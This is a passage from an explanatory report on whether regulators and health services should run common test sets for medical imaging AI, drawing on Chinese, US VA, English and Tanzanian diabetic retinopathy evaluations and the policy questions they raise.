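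Nisheeth Srivastava, who leads the work at IIT Kanpur, expects BODH to replace randomised trials as the default way for outsiders to audit health AI, according to Millennium Post. BODH could make independent accuracy tests much cheaper, but tests on stored cases can't measure what a trial measures. Outsiders can't yet judge even the accuracy tests, though IIT Kanpur could change that by publishing a description of the three existing datasets that includes the number of patients, the source hospitals and scanners, and who labelled the data.

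## Should regulators and health services run common test sets?

India's BODH, still largely a plan, would put a government in charge of testing health AI. Other public bodies have already run such tests, including regulators, which decide what companies may sell, and health services and insurers, which decide what to buy. Most started with diabetic retinopathy, because screening programmes photograph the eyes of millions of people with diabetes and many companies sell software that reads the photographs.

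### China's test databases and its competition

The review centre of China's device regulator, the National Medical Products Administration, set up a platform for AI devices in July 2019. A year later the centre announced a test database and a pilot website for measuring the performance of AI software, according to Li (2020), in *Cutting Edge Tech Developments in China*. The website then covered only diabetic retinopathy. The database held about 15,000 photographs of the back of the eye from eight provinces, including poor-quality images and eyes that had undergone laser surgery. It could supply different subsets for software that graded the disease, checked image quality or decided who needed to go to hospital.

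The National Institutes for Food and Drug Control, a state testing institute, built a separate test set of 6,327 eye photographs from 11 hospitals (Wang, Meng and colleagues, 2023, *Development and Application of a Standardized Testset for an Artificial Intelligence Medical Device*). Of 47 eye doctors who took a qualifying exam, 15 passed. Three of those 15 graded each photograph, and three senior readers then settled the disagreements and checked a sample of the rest, for a total of about 28,000 readings. The hospitals' own labels matched the final answers only 62% of the time.

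The institute tested five algorithms without naming them. Sensitivity for disease that needs a referral ranged from 80% to 86%, and specificity from 73% to 89%. The five algorithms detected only 64% to 75% of moderate disease, the mildest stage that needs a referral.

In 2024 China's regulator issued YY/T 1949-2024, which a commentary, *行业标准《人工智能医疗器械数据集专用要求》*, calls the country's first dataset standard for a specific disease. The voluntary standard sets quality requirements for collections of diabetic eye photographs and methods for checking them. It makes datasets easier to trust but doesn't require companies to test on the same one.

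The National Healthcare Security Administration, which oversees public medical insurance, and the government of the Guangxi region organised the 2026 imaging competition. The rules, 国家医保局's *全国医保影像 AI 识图大赛公告*, set eight tracks: lung cancer and kidney cancer on CT, brain aneurysms on CT angiography, gliomas (a type of brain tumour) and prostate lesions on MRI, breast cancer on mammograms, thyroid cancer on ultrasound, and several diseases on chest X-rays. Teams trained and ran their models on the organisers' cloud system, could not take images out of it, and never saw the test set. Software also had to pass two checks that matter to an insurer, one for fake images and one for duplicated or spliced ones.

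The competition drew 1,332 teams, and 66 reached the finals in October. It awarded 23 first, 43 second and 127 third prizes (法治网, *2026全国医保影像AI识图大赛颁奖大会在广西南宁举办*, 2026). The organisers had planned a dataset of 30 million cases (Guo, *China to Host Global AI Medical Imaging Contest*), but they used 85,800 from 61 top-grade Guangxi hospitals, in proportions that matched local patients (郭, *技术已至，支付渐近*, 2026).

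Guangxi's Healthcare Security Administration reported in *Medical AI Competition in China* (2026) that the scoring also covered how well algorithms handled images from different sources. But a hospital elsewhere can't learn much from the result. The announcements list prizes but no error rates, and the judges in the finals also marked innovation and market potential. All the cases came from large hospitals in one region, although the organisers want to send the winning models to small clinics.

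Winning doesn't replace approval either. Zhang and Yan (2026), in *Approval of AI-Based Medical Devices in China From 2020 to 2025*, counted 154 AI devices approved up to June 2025. Companies submitted clinical trials as the main evidence for 118 of them.

### Health services test the products they might buy

In *Multicenter, Head-to-Head, Real-World Validation Study* (2021), Lee, Yanagihara and colleagues tested eye-screening software on 311,604 images from 23,724 patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) in Seattle and Atlanta. They invited 23 companies, and five took part with seven algorithms, under an agreement that kept the company names out of the results. Each company sent its locked software on a computer that ran offline.

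All seven algorithms were already approved or in clinical use somewhere. Measured against the VA's original readings, their sensitivity ranged from 51% to 86% and their specificity from 60% to 84%. On the 735 visits that experts regraded, only one algorithm did about as well as the VA's own graders on both measures. Another caught 74.4% of cases of proliferative retinopathy, the most dangerous stage, missing 11 of 43.

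In Seattle, where staff didn't routinely dilate patients' pupils, 16% of visits produced unreadable images, compared with 2% in Atlanta. A negative result was right 78% to 91% of the time in Seattle and 91% to 98% in Atlanta, partly because more Atlanta patients were free of the disease. The study provided little evidence about women because 95% of the patients were men.

The English test was much larger, covering 202,886 screening visits by 126,365 people in north-east London. Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues (2025), in *Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy*, invited 25 companies, and eight took part. The team ran the companies' software and published the results by name. The software was meant to clear low-risk patients so that human graders could concentrate on the rest.

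| Product | Referable disease caught | Proliferative disease caught | False alarms | Visits left for human graders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEC | 98.7% | 99.5% | 69.5% | 73.5% |
| EyeArt | 98.2% | 99.4% | 39.8% | 48.5% |
| EyeCheckup | 95.8% | 97.5% | 60.1% | 64.9% |
| OphtAI | 89.8% | 95.8% | 25.5% | 34.1% |
| DRISTi | 87.2% | 98.7% | 44.0% | 49.8% |
| Remidio | 87.0% | 97.1% | 19.1% | 28.3% |
| MONA | 84.2% | 96.8% | 13.5% | 22.8% |
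| Retmarker | 83.7% | 97.7% | 24.6% | 32.7% |

All eight systems did at least as well as the first human grader on the more severe stages. Choosing between some of them involves a trade-off. For example, a programme short of graders might accept MONA's lower sensitivity to cut their reading by three quarters. But EyeArt beat both EyeCheckup and DRISTi on every measure, and buyers could not have learned this from the companies' separate studies.

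Rudnicka and colleagues collected data from about 200,000 visits to measure sensitivity for proliferative disease with similar precision in White, Black and South Asian patients. For the more severe stages, each product's sensitivity typically varied by less than 2 percentage points between groups. False alarm rates varied more, and which group had the higher rate depended on the product. EyeArt raised false alarms for 36% of White patients without referable disease and 48% of Black patients, while DRISTi raised them for 54% of White patients and 38% of Black patients. Performance also varied with age. MONA caught 90% of referable disease in people under 30 and 76% in those aged 75 or over. The paper's conclusion that performance was equitable is better supported for severe disease than for false alarms.

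The UK also tried a standing test collection. In 2020 the National Health Service (NHS) created the National COVID-19 Chest Imaging Database from hospital scans. It gave approved researchers and companies access to one part and held back another for testing models. MIDRC uses the same design, and both collections began with only COVID-19, which soon became less important to hospitals.

### What US and EU law asks for

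Neither the United States nor the EU requires companies to test medical AI on a common dataset. The FDA's advice on reusing test cases, described earlier, applies to data that each company holds itself.

The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires the European Commission to work with measurement and benchmarking bodies to encourage benchmarks for accuracy and robustness. It also requires the test data for high-risk systems, which include most AI medical devices that need outside certification, to be relevant and sufficiently representative, but it does not specify a test set. *Artificial Intelligence-Based Medical Devices for Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in the European Union* (Grzybowski and Jin, 2026) found that the evidence behind certified eye-screening products still varies widely.

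In late 2023, a group of US hospital researchers, joined by officials from the FDA and HHS, proposed in *JAMA* a national network of "assurance laboratories" to test health AI for companies and hospitals. Republican members of Congress objected that large hospitals and technology companies could end up judging their competitors. In 2025, the new leadership of HHS distanced itself from the Coalition for Health AI, the group most closely linked to the idea. A company still doesn't need a laboratory's certificate to sell a device. The most concrete public plan in 2026 is the NIH's Validation Center, which will assess tools from only one research programme.

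### What a compulsory test would add

Most companies don't join voluntary tests. Five of 23 joined the VA study and eight of 25 joined the English study. A 2026 comparison in Tanzania started with 26 systems and ended with four, partly because several developers declined or didn't reply (International Centre for Eye Health, *Comparing AI Models for Diabetic Retinopathy Detection* (2026)). Companies with weak products have the most reason to stay away, so the full range of quality is probably wider than these studies found. A larger share of companies joined the English study, which published their names, than the VA study, which masked them, so publishing names didn't obviously deter them.

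A health service doesn't need a new law to require common testing, because it can refuse to buy software that hasn't been tested. The English diabetic eye screening programme would have strong bargaining power, since it screens over three million people every one to two years, according to Moorfields Eye Hospital's *World-first platform for transparent, fair and equitable use of AI in healthcare*. Test results also help a health service decide what to pay. Lee and colleagues estimated that the three algorithms that matched the VA's graders on moderate or worse disease would save $15 to $18 of an ophthalmologist's time per visit, or $8 to $9 of an optometrist's.

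Small developers could gain the most from a common test set. Five companies that each built a test set as carefully labelled as the Chinese institute's would need about 140,000 readings in total, while one shared set needs 28,000. But if regulators still require a trial and each hospital still requires its own study, the common test adds an expense that large companies can bear more easily.

### Passing by luck or by practice

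An official test gives developers a reason to build for the test. Rotating the cases, the usual remedy, prevents memorising but gives a substandard product a new chance of passing each time it is resubmitted. Suppose a regulator requires a sensitivity of 85% and tests each product on 500 patients with the disease. A product with a true sensitivity of 83% would pass about 12% of the time. If the company could resubmit the same software and be tested on new cases each time, its chance of passing at least once in five attempts would be about 46%.

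The regulator can close the gap by pooling all results for the same version. After five attempts, the product would have been tested on 2,500 patients, and its chance of reaching 85% overall would be about 0.4%. For new versions, the regulator could use the corrections Feng and colleagues developed for successive updates.

A company might also tune its software for the test and sell it with different settings. Six of the eight products in the English study had a second approved threshold that gave fewer false alarms but lower sensitivity. A test result should therefore name the software version and threshold tested, and apply only to them.

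### Who picks the cases

Whoever chooses the mix of cases can change which product scores best, even with honest labels and a hidden test. Wang and colleagues reported how often each algorithm was right on each type of photograph, so their results can be reweighted for a different mix. The table compares the specificity of two of the five algorithms on two mixes. One is the institute's, in which 64% of the photographs without referable disease showed some other eye disease, and the other is an invented screening mix.

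| | Algorithm 1 | Algorithm 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Right on eyes without retinopathy | 98.4% | 99.0% |
| Right on mild retinopathy | 55.7% | 95.8% |
| Right on other eye diseases | 89.4% | 80.2% |
| Specificity, institute's mix | 88.5% | 82.1% |
| Specificity, screening mix (80% healthy, 15% mild, 5% other disease) | 91.5% | 97.6% |

Algorithm 1 scores better on the institute's mix of cases, but in the screening clinic it would raise more than three times as many false alarms as Algorithm 2. A committee that favoured one company could change the proportions to get the result it wanted, and each proportion would look defensible. Publishing results by stage of disease is the best protection, because buyers can then apply their own mix.

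Bodies that run tests can have their own interests. Guangxi wants its competition to build a local industry. Winners that register their products there get priority in the region's price list and its large hospitals, and grants of up to 3 million yuan, according to 黄 and 彭 (2026), in *AI赋能医保影像 推动“人工智能+健康”创新发展*. The rules exclude organisations on government blacklists but not staff of the hospitals that supplied the images, whom MIDRC would have barred. In north-east London, NEC supplies one of the eight products and also the software that stores the screening programme's records. Rudnicka and colleagues state that no company had developed its product on these images, and NEC's false alarm rate doesn't suggest it was favoured. Still, a permanent national test would need a formal rule for such cases.

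### Old cases and other places

An outdated test does more damage if it is compulsory, because companies have to keep building for it. The VA images dated from 2006 to 2018 and came from a single model of camera. Since October 2023, north-east London has invited some patients every two years instead of every year, so the mix of disease at each visit has probably changed since the study.

Screening programmes can renew their test sets cheaply because their graders produce new readings every working day as part of routine care. Few other tasks have such a steady supply of readings. Guangxi's imaging cloud had taken in 17.76 million cases by November 2026, according to 新华网's *新华智见丨让算法从赛场走向诊室* (2026), but these cases would need agreed answers before they could be used for testing, as would BODH's records.

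Even a fresh national test may not apply in another country. Three of the products in the London study were also tested in the Tanzanian study of 689 patients. Both sets of figures below count unreadable images.

| | London: sensitivity | London: specificity | Tanzania: sensitivity | Tanzania: specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OphtAI | 83.5% | 74.5% | 83.9% | 79.0% |
| Remidio | 80.3% | 80.9% | 93.7% | 70.3% |
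| MONA | 75.2% | 86.5% | 89.5% | 76.8% |

OphtAI had the highest sensitivity of the three products in London and the lowest in Tanzania. The software versions and thresholds may have differed. More than half of the Tanzanian patients had referable disease, compared with about 12% of the London visits, and their disease was probably more advanced and easier to see. A Tanzanian health service relying on the London ranking would have picked the product that missed the most disease in its patients.

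A common test therefore still needs the local check described earlier to follow it.

### Who answers for a mistake

Ju Shenghong, a radiologist who judged the Guangxi finals, told 郭 that when AI software misses a disease, the doctor will have to answer for it. An official pass could make doctors less careful while leaving them just as liable. It could also help shield manufacturers from lawsuits. In 2008 the US Supreme Court ruled that the FDA's strictest form of approval blocks many lawsuits by injured patients, and manufacturers might seek similar protection for software that had passed a government test. Legislators would have to settle who is liable before making a test compulsory.

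A published table of results carries less of this risk than a certificate, which can lead people to treat every product that passed as equally safe. From the London table, a hospital can see that one product leaves graders three times as much work as another. *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy*, in the trade journal Retinal Physician, similarly notes that existing approvals don't guarantee a product is ready for real clinics.

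Regulators have tested other products centrally. In the EU, reference laboratories check manufacturers' claims for the riskiest blood tests, such as those for HIV. But a blood sample with HIV is much the same in any laboratory, while an eye photograph depends on the camera, the pupil and the patient. A single pass mark therefore suits imaging software less well, except perhaps as a minimum standard for detecting dangerous disease. Missing a quarter of cases of proliferative retinopathy, as one VA algorithm did, should probably keep a product off the market anywhere.

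Compulsory tests also make sense only where several products do the same job. Zhang and Yan's list includes 14 programs for finding lung nodules on CT and six for diabetic retinopathy. Fifteen types of product had at least three approvals each, and together they make up 76 of the 154 devices. A regulator could start with lung nodules and eye screening, for which the Chinese review centre had already published test methods by 2020. For a device with no competitors, a common test set would cost as much to build as a private one, and buyers would have no other product to compare.
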